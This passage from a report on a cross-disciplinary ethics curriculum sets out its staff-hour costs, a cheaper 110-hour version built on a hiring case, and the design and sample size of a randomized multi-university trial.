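| Follow-up after graduation | One survey and reminders | 40 |
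| Writing the cases | 2 cases × 60 hours, first time only | 120 |
| Total | | 1,020 |

That is about five staff hours per student, or nearly two-thirds of one person's 1,600-hour working year, spread over the degree. Later cohorts would need about 900 hours each if the cases needed little rewriting. The figures for marking and coordination are probably the least certain. If marking took twice as long, the total would rise to 1,320 hours.

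Fitting the curriculum into the degree may be as hard as funding it. The 32 class hours are nearly twice the 18 core hours that CS2023 sets aside for society, ethics and the profession. Some of them could replace existing ethics classes, and computing students could do their part of the hiring case in a machine learning course that already teaches error rates. The joint sessions would still need a time when students from all three departments are free.

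### A version for about 110 hours

A university without the resources for this could run the hiring case once, over two two-hour sessions in existing courses. One teacher would take each class, and a second, from another department, would attend the session with the joint decision. For 200 students in five classes, that is 30 hours of teaching and 15 of preparation. Adapting a published case might take 20 hours and coordination another 15. Marking 50 team pages at 15 minutes each and 200 short follow-up tests at five minutes each would add about 29 hours, for a total of roughly 110.

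This version leaves out repetition, the agent exercise and follow-up after graduation. It should keep the joint decision and the later test, because without them it would be another short module with no evidence that students can apply what it teaches. A university without a law department could invite a local lawyer to the second session or share a lawyer with another university by video.

The case doesn't need expensive equipment either. Students can compare invitation rates in a spreadsheet and read the files on paper. Printed files would help at a university like Kisii, where most students could not afford an internet connection off campus, according to Awuor.

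### A trial of the curriculum

A fair trial would need three groups. One would study the cases in mixed teams. Another would study the same cases for the same number of hours, but in separate classes for each discipline. The third would have its usual teaching and take the curriculum after the trial. Comparing the mixed teams with the usual teaching would show whether the curriculum works, and comparing them with the separate classes would show whether mixing disciplines adds anything.

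Several universities would have to take part, since few could supply enough students alone. Each would randomly assign the students within every department to the three groups. Most of the teachers should not have designed the cases, because courses tend to look better when their designers teach them. Some students would talk to friends in other groups, which could make the differences between groups look smaller, but they couldn't pass on the answers because the later test uses a new case.

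The main outcome would be each student's score on the test six months later, given by two markers who don't know the student's group. The researchers should publish their planned analysis before they start. A year after graduation, they could give a similar task to everyone they can reach and ask each person about the last time they had a concern at work, whom they told and what happened. These answers would be self-reported, but all three groups would answer the same questions.

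To plan the trial's size, suppose the mixed teams score 0.29 standard deviations higher than students with the usual teaching. That was the average effect in the pooled science studies when someone other than the author taught the course. If students' scores were independent, the trial would need 187 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs more because students in the same class share a teacher and influence each other. If differences between classes account for 5% of the variation in scores, and five students in each class of 25 miss the later test, the trial needs about 20 classes per group, or 500 students per group and 1,500 in all.

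The difference between mixed teams and separate classes will probably be smaller, because both groups study the same cases. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 40 classes, or 1,000 students, in each group. The extra expense might be worthwhile, because joint timetables and second teachers are among the hardest parts of the curriculum to provide. If separate classes work just as well, a university could keep the cases and the tests, let each department teach its own students, and save at least the second teacher's 120 hours in class.
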